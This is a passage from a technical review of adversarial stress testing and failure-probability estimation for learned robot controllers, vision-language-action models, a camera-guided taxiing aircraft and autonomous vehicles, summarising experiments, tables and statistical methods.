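Shi and colleagues chose these limits to match what the robot might encounter in use. Its controller gets the robot's orientation from a state estimator, a program that combines data from several sensors. The researchers compared the estimator's output with motion capture measurements while the robot walked on flat indoor ground, and found errors of up to almost 3°. Errors tend to be considerably larger on rough or slippery ground, or when something pushes the robot. They did not attack the joint sensors because these are much more accurate.

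The controller withstood errors of 2°, but the estimator is sometimes wrong by nearly 3°, so there is no safety margin. Errors that large are not enough on their own to cause a fall, as the robot in the indoor test had errors near 3° and kept walking. The attack needs a particular sequence of errors, combined with velocity commands that destabilize the robot. Independent noise would almost never produce that sequence. Real estimator errors are more worrying because they grow when the robot slips, which is when it most needs an accurate reading. Shi and colleagues call the risk of such failures in operation "non-negligible" but don't estimate their probability.

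### Why combinations succeed

Within the same limits, no adversary that perturbed only one channel made the robot fall under this controller, but adversaries that perturbed any two channels, or all three, did. One plausible reason is that the channels affect the robot in different ways. A change in the command can put the robot in an awkward posture, and a false orientation reading can then disrupt its recovery.

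An experiment on stairs fits this explanation. An adversary that could observe the terrain turned the robot towards the edge of a step before making it fall. On flat ground, it attacked without turning the robot first. A tester who checks pushes, sensor errors and commands in separate runs would therefore miss the failures that need two of them at once.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, cites the ANYmal result as showing that attackers can exploit particular phases of the gait. This is probably true, but Shi and colleagues did not measure when in the stride their perturbations did the most harm.

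The weakness isn't limited to neural networks. With the same limits on commands and orientation errors, an adversary also made a simulated Unitree A1, a smaller four-legged robot, fall while it was using a conventional model predictive controller.

### What the adversary should maximise

Many earlier attacks used the negative of the controller's reward as the adversary's reward. Shi and colleagues tried this too, and also removed parts of their own reward one at a time.

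| Adversary's reward | Training iterations until convergence | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 240 | Yes |
| Negative of the controller's reward | 320 | No |
| Without the −1 per step | 280 | No |
| Without the tilt and shaking terms | 650 | Yes |
| Without the torque term | 720 | Yes |

The result in the second row comes from the walking controller's reward, which includes penalties for such things as high torque and poor tracking of the commanded speed. Suppose a stumbling robot earns −0.1 per step, or −50 over 500 steps. A fall ends the run, and all later steps count as zero. An adversary that minimizes the total will therefore keep the robot stumbling for as long as possible. Without the −1 per step, Shi and colleagues' own reward probably has a similar flaw, since the adversary earns points for shaking the robot only while the run lasts.

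A different reward for the controller can reverse this result. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) also attacked a simulated ANYmal with an adversary whose reward was the negative of the controller's. The adversary falsified the measurements, and the robot fell in 10 of 30 four-second runs. Uniform random noise with the same maximum size caused one fall in 30 runs. The controller's reward was 0.3 times its forward speed, minus a small penalty for torque. At the usual 3.7 m/s that comes to about +1 per step, so a fall greatly reduced the controller's total reward and raised the adversary's. Before negating a reward, a tester should check whether a badly performing robot still earns more than a fallen one.

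In the same experiment, the one-step gradient method that Huang and colleagues used on Atari games caused two falls in 30 runs, barely more than random noise did. The method changes the action at each step as much as possible but doesn't account for where the robot will be a second later.

Siyyal, Maestre and colleagues (2025), in *A Constraints-aware Antagonistic Controller with Disturbance-adaptive Attacks*, argue that an attacker should aim first to violate constraints and second to raise the cost. Their attacker takes over the control inputs of a system with a model predictive controller. It assumes that outside disturbances will work against it and looks for inputs that do harm even then. Because the cost is convex, its maximum lies at the extremes of the permitted inputs, so the algorithm can try every sequence of extremes. Over five steps, there are 32 sequences for one input and about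 a million for the four rotors of a drone.

The paper's main example is the system x[t+1] = x[t] + u[t] + w[t], with the state confined to |x| ≤ 5 and the input to |u| ≤ 1. The attack on the cost pushes the state upward and reaches a cost of 50.4 at the last step. The attack on the constraint pushes the state downward and breaks the limit at a cost of 47.3. This shows that a run can be unsafe without having the highest cost, but it doesn't show that the cost is a bad target. If the cost is the squared deviation, 50.4 corresponds to a state of about 7, so the first attack also broke the constraint. On a simulated drone, the two attacks looked much the same, and both tipped it to 90°.

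The formulation also has a problem. It penalizes its slack variables, which measure how far each state may exceed its limit, so it allows a violation but doesn't reward one. The ANYmal experiments are stronger evidence for the principle, because in them the choice of objective determined whether the robot fell.

### Training with random disturbances and with the adversary

The usual protection for learned controllers is domain randomisation, which randomly varies forces, sensor noise and physical properties during training. Shi and colleagues trained one walking controller without random pushes and another with pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. They then trained an adversary against each controller and gradually lowered the adversary's force limit until the robot stayed up. The second controller withstood larger forces, but its adversary could still make the robot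 fall with pushes of 100 newtons or less, by applying them in a more harmful order than any the robot had met in training.

Further training against the adversary helped more. This fine-tuning starts from the controller's existing weights and replaces some of the random disturbances with the adversary's perturbations. The fine-tuned controller withstood the largest forces of the three and improved most clearly on uneven ground. These force limits are useful for comparing controllers, but each depends on how well its adversary has learned.

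During fine-tuning of the DARPA controller, the adversary replaced random disturbances with a probability of only 5%, because a robot that faces it too often becomes overcautious. Fine-tuning barely affected ordinary walking, changing the error in following the commanded speed by less than 0.01 m/s on four kinds of terrain. The original controller soon lost its balance on a wet whiteboard and on a mattress, and the fine-tuned one coped better with both.

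Shi and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the improved controller. The adversary failed to make the robot fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. It also failed on the real robot, where an operator added pushes by hand.

### Why a failed renewed attack is not a proof

The new adversary's failure is good evidence that fine-tuning repaired the weakness the first one had found, because the same kind of training had succeeded against the original controller. However, the study contains several reasons to doubt that no other weaknesses remain.

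Two of the five rewards in the table above failed to produce a fall, although the other three produced falls within the limits. A team that had tried only the negative of the controller's reward would have seen training converge and might have declared the controller safe. Training can also settle on one strategy when others exist. By changing the weights in the reward, Shi and colleagues obtained adversaries that made the body hit a front leg or drove a knee motor past its torque limit.

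Fine-tuning can also leave other weaknesses in place. Shi and colleagues trained a controller with random pushes from the front and back but none from the side. The first adversary made the robot fall by pushing it to the left. After fine-tuning, the robot resisted pushes to the left, but a second adversary could still make it fall to the right. A second attack limited to leftward pushes would have failed and given a false impression of safety. Another round of fine-tuning strengthened both sides.

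The new adversary against the DARPA controller couldn't alter the 208 height measurements, which Shi and colleagues think are probably vulnerable too. They acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to find every weakness. A certificate could provide such a guarantee, but the certificates in the earlier sections cover networks with a few inputs and plants without legs that strike the ground.

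### A humanoid and an adversary that waits

In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (2025), Zhang, Cao and colleagues apply the method to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. Their adversary also chooses at each step whether to attack, and each attack reduces its reward. It can alter the robot's measurements, its terrain map, the controller's actions and the strength of the motors. In one run, the adversary did not attack while the robot was on flat ground, then made it fall with a few perturbations as it was about to climb stairs.

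The random baseline allows an unusually direct comparison, because the random perturbations had the same channels and limits as the adversary's. The table gives the controllers' success rates.

| Perturbations during training | Under random perturbations | Under the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| Random | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversary's | 97.4% | 95.7% |

Random training raised the success rate under random perturbations by 17 percentage points but made no difference against the adversary. A tester who used only random perturbations would have judged both controllers in the last two rows good, with success rates three points apart. As with the renewed attack on ANYmal, a different adversary might do better than the one used to measure the 95.7%.

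Adversarial training also helped with disturbances that the adversary hadn't chosen. On the real robot, each controller attempted to cross slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass, 20 times each. The randomly trained controller succeeded in 64 of its 100 attempts, and the adversarially trained one in 90. On stairs, the success rate rose from 45% to 85%. This is the best answer so far to the objection that worst-case perturbations are too artificial to matter, at least when engineers use them for training.

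An adversary that attacked at every step during training produced an overcautious controller, which performed worse without disturbances than one trained on random disturbances. Setting the penalty per attack too high also hurt training, because the adversary then attacked too rarely for the controller to learn anything.

### Robot arms that follow written instructions

Since 2025, much of the work on attacks has moved to vision-language-action models. These are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output a robot arm's movements. The usual attack puts a small patterned patch in the camera's view. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) optimises the pattern so that the network's internal representation of the image changes as much as possible and no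 longer fits the instruction. The method needs no knowledge of the robot.

A patch also hides part of the scene, so an experiment needs a control patch without the optimised pattern. *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes one in its tests of Xu and colleagues' attack, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) includes one in tests of its own attack. Both use simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The table gives the share of tasks the robot completed.

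| Model and tasks | No patch | Control patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, long tasks (Wu and colleagues) | 91.0% | 80.0% | 9.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, goal tasks (Wu and colleagues) | 94.0% | 95.0% | 20.0% |
| OpenVLA, long tasks (Wu and colleagues) | 54.2% | 24.2% | 0.8% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO tasks (*Hidden in Plain Sight*) | 76.5% | 60.5% | 0% |

The optimised patch did far more harm than the control in every row, but the control alone eliminated between none and more than half of the model's successes. Without the control results, a reader would attribute the whole loss to the optimiser.

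In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) printed an optimised texture on a sphere with a radius of 3 cm and placed it in the workspace of a real two-arm robot. The success rate of one model, Pi0, fell from 60% to 28%, and that of another, RDT, from 43% to 18%. Part of the loss may come from having any unfamiliar ball on the table, which the study did not control for. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark of unoptimised disturbances, found that models kept on average only 78% of their usual success when a distracting object was present, and 33% when something blocked the view. Across all its disturbances, success fell from 79–97% to 40–63%, so even untargeted tests reveal serious weaknesses in these models.

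Yang and colleagues also varied the objective of their attack. In the simpler simulated scenes, the full objective lowered RDT's success rate by 32 percentage points. The drop was 19 points without the term for task failure and 15 with that term alone. As with ANYmal, the attack worked best when its objective targeted failure directly and included other terms to guide the search.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the model recovers after the attack stops. They let the patch act for about two seconds after it first affected the robot's movements, then removed it and let the model continue from wherever the arm and the objects were. On the long tasks, the model succeeded in only 36% of cases. Two further controls used random errors in the arm's movements, each as large as the error the patch had caused at the same moment. The model recovered in 90% of cases when the random errors changed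 direction each time, and in 87% when they kept one random direction throughout.

The second control matters because persistent random disturbances came close to the worst case in the slow linear loop. Here, neither the size nor the persistence of the errors explains the damage, and Wu and colleagues did not identify what does. No object had left the workspace, so the tasks were still physically possible, but the model ran out of time. The researchers also tested an extra module as a defence, with the patch still in view. The module, trained on states that the attack had produced, completed 47% of the long tasks when it took control 0.4 seconds after the patch took effect, but only 21% when it took control after two seconds.

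## Finding the most likely failure of a camera-guided taxiing aircraft

The adversary that made ANYmal fall could use any perturbation within its limits, however improbable. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that a search can nearly always find some failure, such as by making an oncoming car swerve into the lane at the last moment. Such a crash gives an engineer little to fix. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied the method to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images.

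### Rewarding likely failures

The method treats the simulator as a black box with four functions:

- *Initialise* loads a starting state.
- *Step* applies a disturbance and advances the simulation by one time step.
- *IsTerminal* checks whether the run has ended.
- *IsFailure* checks whether the state is a failure.

If disturbances at different steps are independent, the probability of a whole sequence is the product p(w[0])·p(w[1])·…·p(w[T−1]). The adversary has to make this product as large as possible while still causing a failure. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the adversary can collect its reward one step at a time:

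- log p(w[t]) at every step before the run ends
- 0 if the run ends in failure
- −α − β·(distance from failure) if the run ends safely.

The constants α and β are so large that any failure should score higher than any safe run. Among failures, the more likely ones score higher.

Suppose the changes to camera images are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1% of the brightness scale. Ignoring a constant, the log-likelihood of a change of size δ is then −½(δ/1%)². Consider two runs of ten images in which the aircraft leaves the taxiway. In the first, one image changes by 6% and the others don't change, so the log-likelihood is −18. In the second, every image changes by 1.5%, so the log-likelihood is 10 × (−1.125) = −11.25. The second run is about 850 times as likely (e^6.75), even though its changes add up to 15% rather than 6%. If a sustained disturbance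 had to reach 2% per image to push the aircraft off the taxiway, its log-likelihood would be −20, and the single 6% change would be more likely.

### From 128 pixels to one number

The aircraft is a Cessna 208B in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, taxiing at 5 m/s. Once a second, a camera on its right wing takes a picture, which software shrinks to 8 × 16 grey pixels. A network with 32 ReLU units estimates the distance from the centreline, d, in metres and the heading error, θ, in degrees. The rudder command is 0.015d + 0.008θ. A run fails if the aircraft strays more than 10 m from the centreline and ends safely if the aircraft travels 200 m first.

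The controller did well in ordinary conditions. Julian and colleagues ran 400 simulations with random starting positions and times of day under four kinds of cloud cover. After 20 seconds the aircraft was on average 0.29 m from the centreline, and never more than about 1 m.

At each step, Julian and colleagues have the adversary choose a single number, δ, instead of setting every pixel separately, which would require searching 128 dimensions. The size of δ limits how much any pixel may change on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A neural network verifier called Marabou then finds the permitted image that raises the rudder command most, or lowers it most if δ is negative. Marabou needs the network's weights, so the method treats only the simulator as a black box.

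The disturbance model assigns a normal distribution to δ. The published scores match

score per step = −0.919 − ½(δ/0.01)²,

which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.01.

### What the search found

The main solver was Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of disturbance sequences. At each node it follows the branch with the highest sum of average score so far and a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. When it adds a new node, it estimates the score for the rest of the run by choosing disturbances at random, then updates the averages along the path back to the root. Unlike Monte Carlo sampling, it uses earlier runs to guide later ones.

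The adversary chose from a short list of values for δ. With two values, every image changes by the full limit, and the adversary decides only the direction.

| Values of δ | Largest pixel change | Steps to failure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.027 | no failure found | – |
| 2 | 0.028 | 26 | −125.8 |
| 2 | 0.029 | 24 | −123.0 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 21 | −147.9 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 11 | −98.1 |
| 6 | 0.035 | 46 | −249.5 |

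At 0.040, steering left at every step was enough to drive the aircraft off the taxiway. At 0.035 it wasn't, so the search turned the aircraft right first and then sharply left. With six values, the search made the aircraft swing back and forth across the centreline until it left the taxiway, much as a well-timed square wave drives an oscillating loop.

The most likely failure in the table also has the strongest disturbances and the fewest steps, unlike in the invented example. Stronger disturbances make each step less likely, but they reduce the number of steps from 26 to 11.

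The last row shows that the solver can miss a more likely failure. That search used six values, including the two full-strength ones, so the sequence that scored −147.9 was available, but it returned one that scored −249.5. Searches with three and four values also missed the better sequence. The tree search for ACAS Xu guaranteed the smallest error for a given collision, but this solver has no such guarantee, so "most likely failure" here means only the most likely one found so far.

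The failures were still useful for diagnosis. The attack darkened the lines at the edge of the taxiway in the images, and the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. When Julian and colleagues replayed the attack from different points along the taxiway, the aircraft reached the edge only if it crossed between dashes. An engineer could, for example, add training images from those positions.

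### Random images

For comparison, Julian and colleagues replaced Marabou with random sampling. At each step they drew 5,000 random image changes, which took about as long as running Marabou, and used the one that altered the rudder command most. With a limit of 0.035, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 m from the centreline. This baseline is stronger than plain Monte Carlo sampling because the tree search still chose the direction at each step.

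The cause is that random changes to different pixels mostly cancel, as random disturbances at different time steps did in the scalar loop. If the network's response were linear and equally strong for all 128 pixels, the worst of 5,000 uniform random changes would move the rudder only about a fifth as far as the worst permitted change.

Sampling random pixel noise can instead estimate how likely the aircraft is to reach the centreline. *SAVER* (2024) describes a test on a version of the same task, in which Gaussian noise corrupts the images and the aircraft starts 5 m off the centreline. With 381 runs, the measured distribution of final positions is within 10 percentage points of the true one everywhere, with 99.9% confidence. *SAVER* concludes that the aircraft's probability of getting within 1 m of the centreline is below 90%.

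Random sampling is more competitive when the disturbances are restricted to natural ones, because a few physical quantities give a much smaller space to search than 128 free pixels. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) varies only the time of day and the clouds in its search for images that lead the aircraft off the runway. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) train an image generator that varies only with a few physical quantities, such as lighting. In their emergency braking experiments, uniform sampling found most of the failing runs.

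### How the disturbance model affects the ranking

The scores for the taxiing aircraft assume that each image receives an independent disturbance, but dirt on a lens or a low sun affects many images in a row. If a single draw set the size of the disturbance for a whole run, the penalty would count only once. The 11-step failure at 0.040 would then score −8.9 and the 26-step failure at 0.028 would score −4.8, reversing their order.

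Runs of different lengths are hard to compare because their scores are probability densities, which depend on the units of δ. The constant is −0.919 per step when δ is measured in standard deviations. On the brightness scale it would be +3.7, and the 26-step run would again rank first.

The probability in this model also depends only on the size of the largest pixel change. Hardly any random perturbation of that size would steer the aircraft the way Marabou's does, so the objection that worst sequences do not arise by chance also applies here, even though the method weights sequences by likelihood.

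A realistic model can still leave out something important. Lee and colleagues stress-tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for crewed aircraft, and found near-collisions in which one aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards the other. They judged these encounters to be even rarer than their model predicted, because the simulator did not include the early traffic alerts that make pilots more careful.

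### Comparing two controllers

Lee and colleagues also used the method to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS. They ran two simulators side by side and rewarded the adversary when one system failed and the other didn't. They searched 2,700 encounters in each direction and kept the ten best sequences from each encounter. ACAS X alone failed in 28 of the 27,000 sequences, and TCAS alone in 39. These counts agree with random simulations in which ACAS X was safer overall, though they aren't failure rates. The search also produced specific cases for the developers to examine, such as encounters with high vertical speeds, where ACAS X sometimes alerted too late.

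In a separate test of ACAS X, plain Monte Carlo sampling found no near-collisions at any computing time tried, while tree search found more as computing time increased.

Testers have since extended the method to ships. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* describes an adversary that steers several ships towards a ship with a collision avoidance system. The adversary cannot observe the simulator's full state, so its network has a memory of earlier observations. Testers can also use the trained adversary to test another version of the system.

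### Tree search in a flight management system

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) compared adaptive stress testing directly with random sampling. They tested software under development for commercial aircraft that turns a list of waypoints into a detailed flight path. A turn counted as a failure if its stated length disagreed with the length calculated from its angle and radius. The disturbances were the positions of the waypoints and the wind at each one.

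Each method had 5,000 runs on flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The cross-entropy method repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the most dangerous samples and draws new ones from it. The developers' usual test takes routes from a navigation database.

| Method | Failures | Share of runs | First failure at run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 4,394 | 88% | 61 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 0.48% | 249 |
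| Monte Carlo sampling | 5 | 0.1% | 128 |
| Routes from the database | 0 | 0% | – |

Many of the 4,394 failures are nearly identical, because once the search finds a failure, it tries small variations of it to find a more likely one. The count therefore overstates the number of separate defects. Many failures came from two identical waypoints in a row. Others, which only the tree search found, had waypoints that were close together but not identical.

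Moss and colleagues report that the tree search found failures about ten times as likely as those found by Monte Carlo sampling. This figure needs some caution because their formula divides one logarithm by another, while the reported values make sense only as ratios of the likelihoods themselves. Their reward also favoured severe failures, so the search did not aim only for likely ones. The software contains no neural controller and receives no feedback during the flight, so the result is evidence about search methods rather than closed-loop systems.

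When the search chose the disturbances, 88% of runs failed. Only the Monte Carlo row estimates how often the software fails under the assumed distribution. Five of its 5,000 runs failed, which gives a failure rate of 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03% to 0.23%.

Adaptive stress testing can therefore suggest which failure to fix first, but it can't give the total probability of failure. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) note in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of each of the others. But if that failure has a probability of one in a million, and a thousand others have half that probability each, the total is about one in 2,000. The bound also holds only if the search found the true maximum, and Koren and colleagues warn that it can get stuck at a local one. For the same reason,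 a search that finds no failures doesn't show that there are none.

### Sampling many likely failures

Some methods try to sample the whole range of likely failures instead of looking for one. Earlier versions, such as the cross-entropy method, typically fitted simple distributions and worked poorly on long sequences of disturbances. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model, a kind of network that learns to turn random noise into new examples resembling its training data. The method starts with disturbances from the assumed distribution, simulates them, keeps those that came closest to failure and retrains the model on them. It repeats this with a stricter threshold each time until the model produces failures.

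To check the results, the researchers collected 1,000 true failures of each system by Monte Carlo sampling. For a simulated lunar lander, this took two billion runs, or 520 days on a single processor core. Coverage is the share of these true failures that have a generated failure nearby.

| System and method | Runs that fail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, diffusion model | 67% | 88% |
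| Lunar lander, adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance, diffusion model | 69% | 98% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance, adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |

Low coverage is expected from a method that looks for a single failure. It becomes a problem when a team fixes that failure and assumes it has also fixed the others.

The advantage over random sampling varies widely. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated car at an intersection. When the other vehicle came from the south, 707 million random runs produced 1,028 collisions, while 21% of the diffusion model's runs ended in a collision. When it came from the north, the model's collision rate was 0.48%, about six times the random rate, after 90 hours of training.

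*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies both methods to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the test scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the disturbance is an error in the other vehicle's perceived position.

| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of collisions |
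|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Warner and colleagues write that both methods found collisions in just 300 runs, but each method had first trained on 1,000 other runs. None of the 2,000 random runs ended in a collision, but by the 3/N rule this shows only that the collision rate under random sampling is below 0.15%, with about 95% confidence.

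Adaptive stress testing found collisions far more often, but the collisions were less likely, even though the method is supposed to maximise likelihood. Warner and colleagues found one reason in the error sequences. A collision requires errors to the left, but the adversary first added unnecessary errors to the right. In an earlier trial, reducing the penalty for safe runs led the search to find more likely collisions, but less often. Four of the diffusion model's nine collisions were not the planner's fault, because the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the other vehicle.

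The truck study's disturbance model represents the largest errors a specification would allow, rather than measured noise from a real sensor. Warner and colleagues argue that a sensor within the specification should be at least as safe. That holds for smaller errors of the same kind, but not necessarily for a slow drift in one direction, because the model draws a new error at every step.

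## Estimating how often a simulated humanoid falls and a simulated car crashes

Uesato and colleagues estimated the total probability of failure for two kinds of trained controller, one that drives a car and one that keeps a humanoid upright. Adaptive stress testing can't provide this estimate. Their main tool is a network that predicts how likely a run is to fail from a given start, which also speeds up the search for individual failures.

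The adversary chooses only the starting conditions, and only from the distribution the controller faces in ordinary operation. It can't push the robot or falsify a sensor reading. Random testing would eventually find the same failures, so the objection that worst-case perturbations never arise by chance doesn't apply.

### The car and the humanoid

The car drives in the racing simulator TORCS. Each run uses a new track, described by 12 numbers, and fails if the car hits a wall. The humanoid has 21 degrees of freedom and starts each run in a different standing pose. Uesato and colleagues took these poses from recordings in which another controller had kept the humanoid upright, so that no run would start from a pose where a fall was unavoidable. A run fails if the humanoid's head drops below 0.7 m.

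The experiments tested five controllers for each task. The median car controller crashed once in 1,000 random runs, and the median humanoid controller fell once in 110,000. Training a humanoid controller took just under 300,000 runs. Testing the median humanoid controller after training with another 300,000 random runs would still leave a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls, and testing it with only 10,000 would leave a 91% chance.

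### A predictor trained on weaker controllers

Let f(x) be the probability that a run starting from x ends in failure. It can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 because the outcome also depends on chance events during the run, which the tester neither controls nor observes. A tester who knew f would find a failure fastest by starting every run from the x where f is highest.

Learning f from runs of the finished humanoid controller is impractical because a classifier needs many examples of falls, and 300,000 runs would contain about three. Uesato and colleagues instead used runs recorded during training, when earlier versions of the controller failed much more often. They left out the beginning of training, when failures were very frequent, and kept the last 200,000 runs for the humanoid and the last 150,000 for the car. A team that trained the controller can get these data without extra runs, but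 an outside tester would need the training records as well as the finished network.

The predictor takes as input the starting condition, how far training had progressed and, for the humanoid, how much random noise the training algorithm was adding to the actions. Falls were rare even in the humanoid's training records, so its predictor compares each new pose with the 32 most similar poses in those records. It outputs a higher risk when none of the 32 is close.

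A simplified case shows why weaker controllers help. Suppose the failure probability is g(x)·h(θ), where g measures how hard the start x is and h measures how weak the controller θ is. If an earlier version fails 100 times as often as the finished one, its runs contain 100 times as many failures to learn g from. The predictor may get h badly wrong for the finished controller, but this multiplies all its predictions by the same factor, so the ranking of starts doesn't change.

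### Finding the first failure

To search for a failure, the adversary draws 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses at random, applies the predictor to all of them and runs the controller only on the one with the highest predicted risk. If the controller doesn't fail, the adversary draws a new batch. Always testing the start with the highest predicted risk overall would be faster if the predictor were perfect, but with an imperfect predictor the adversary could keep repeating a harmless start forever.

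Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler method that replays the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, most recent first. The table gives the expected number of runs until the first failure for the median of the five controllers.

| How the tester chooses the start | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Replay of training failures | no gain | 10,000 |
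| With the failure predictor | 5 | 33 |

Replay didn't help with the car because the car was trained on sharper turns than the test used. Fewer than 20 of the recorded tracks could occur in the test, and none of them caused a crash.

Random testing took an average of 2.7 hours to find a car crash and 77 hours to find a humanoid fall. The guided search took 1.1 minutes for the car, plus 5 minutes to train the predictor, and 6 minutes for the humanoid, plus 70 minutes of training (50 in the appendix). With training included, the search was 27 times as fast as random testing for the car and 61 times as fast for the humanoid. These speedups are far below the ratios in the table because training the predictors took most of the time. The number of runs would matter more on a real robot, where each run is expensive.

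Batch size had a moderate effect. Batches a tenth as large raised the median number of runs needed to 23 for the car and 173 for the humanoid, and batches ten times as large lowered it to 3 and 11. Even with the worst of 10,000 poses, the humanoid stayed up in about 32 of 33 runs.

### Whether weak and strong controllers fail alike

The method assumes that starts that were hard for earlier versions of the controller are still hard for the finished one. The search wastes runs on any starts that the predictor rates as dangerous but the finished controller can handle. It also rarely tries starts that the earlier versions handled well, even if the finished controller fails from them. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the finished controller's failures look nothing like those of the earlier versions.

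The replay results partially test the assumption. One of the five humanoid controllers never fell from any of the poses that had made it fall in training, but the predictor found a fall for every controller, in an average of 56 runs or fewer. So a finished controller can handle the recorded poses and still be prone to falling from similar ones, which a predictor can identify but a replay can't.

*BlinkMimic* (Chen, November 2026) is less encouraging. Chen trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to imitate 40 recorded human movements, each several minutes long. During training, the robot's actions are noisy, its physical properties vary at random, and its runs start in the middle of a recording. The deployed controller averages the network's weights over recent training steps and must follow each recording from beginning to end without noise. Its last remaining failures occurred at a few points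 that it reached only after minutes of movement, and failure counts from training gave the wrong locations for them.

Chen therefore tested the averaged controller at intervals under deployment conditions and used its failures to decide where the robot should practise. In an earlier version of the method, this reduced late failures from 55 to 14 across three training runs. In the final version, they fell from 18 to 9, but Chen considers these too few failures to establish the effect. The experiment tested a way to choose where to practise, not a way to predict failures, and Chen's counts didn't allow for noise, whereas the predictor of Uesato and colleagues does. But the experiment shows that a controller can fail differently in training and in use.

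Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, relaxed the assumption. Their adversary reuses what it learned from attacking earlier systems, but also learns how much weight to give each one and how to adapt that knowledge to the new system. This improved the adversary's performance even when the systems had substantially different types of failure.

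### Importance sampling by hand

Importance sampling estimates the failure rate in ordinary operation from guided runs. The tester uses hard starts more often than they normally occur, then reduces the weight of each failure in proportion to how over-represented its start was.

Suppose that 1% of starting poses are hard, and that the robot falls in one of every 100 runs from them. From the other 99% it falls once in a million runs. The overall failure probability is then

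0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0001.

A test of 10,000 random runs would contain one fall on average.

Suppose the tester now starts half of the 10,000 runs from hard poses, and these 5,000 runs produce about 50 falls. Hard poses made up 50% of the test instead of the usual 1%, so each of these falls counts as 0.01/0.5 = 1/50 of a fall. The weighted total is about 1, and dividing it by 10,000 runs gives the correct estimate of about 0.0001. A fall from an easy pose would count as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 falls, because easy poses were about half as frequent as usual.

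In general, if P(x) is the ordinary probability of a start and Q(x) its probability in the test, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) · Σ W_i·C_i, with W_i = P(x_i)/Q(x_i),

where C_i is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average for any Q that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing. The choice of Q determines only how widely the estimates scatter around the true value.

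### The square-root rule

It might seem best to choose starts in proportion to their risk, but Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimates scatter least when

Q(x) is proportional to √f(x) · P(x).

The scatter depends on the average of W²·C, which is the sum of P(x)²·f(x)/Q(x) over all starts. This sum is smallest when P(x)²·f(x)/Q(x)² is the same for every start, because otherwise moving a little probability from one start to another could lower it. The best Q(x) is therefore proportional to P(x)·√f(x).

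In the example, f is 0.01 for hard poses and 0.000001 for easy ones, a ratio of 10,000. The square root of this ratio is 100, so hard poses make up almost exactly half of the test, as assumed above. The variance is 25 times smaller than with random sampling, so the tester needs 1/25 as many runs for the same accuracy.

Choosing poses in proportion to f rather than its square root would make 99% of the runs start from hard poses. The test would contain nearly twice as many falls, but the variance would be no smaller than with random sampling, because the occasional fall from an easy pose would count about 100 times. If chance played no part in the runs, f would be 0 or 1 for every pose, and taking the square root would make no difference.

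In practice the tester has only the predictor's estimate of f. The algorithm draws a random start x and accepts it with probability √f(x); otherwise it draws again. It runs the controller only on accepted starts. For each failure, it adds 1/√f(x) to a total. It then divides the total by the number of runs and multiplies the result by the average of √f over a large random sample of starts. If the predictor overestimates every risk by the same factor, that factor cancels out. The tester can also replace the square root with another power to allow for errors in the predictor.

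### Risk estimates and a choice among 50 controllers

Uesato and colleagues counted how many runs each method needed to come within a factor of three of the true failure probability in 95% of attempts. They measured the true probabilities by random sampling, with 5 million runs for the car and 20 million for the humanoid.

| Method | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
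| Importance sampling with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Reduction | 14-fold | 34-fold |

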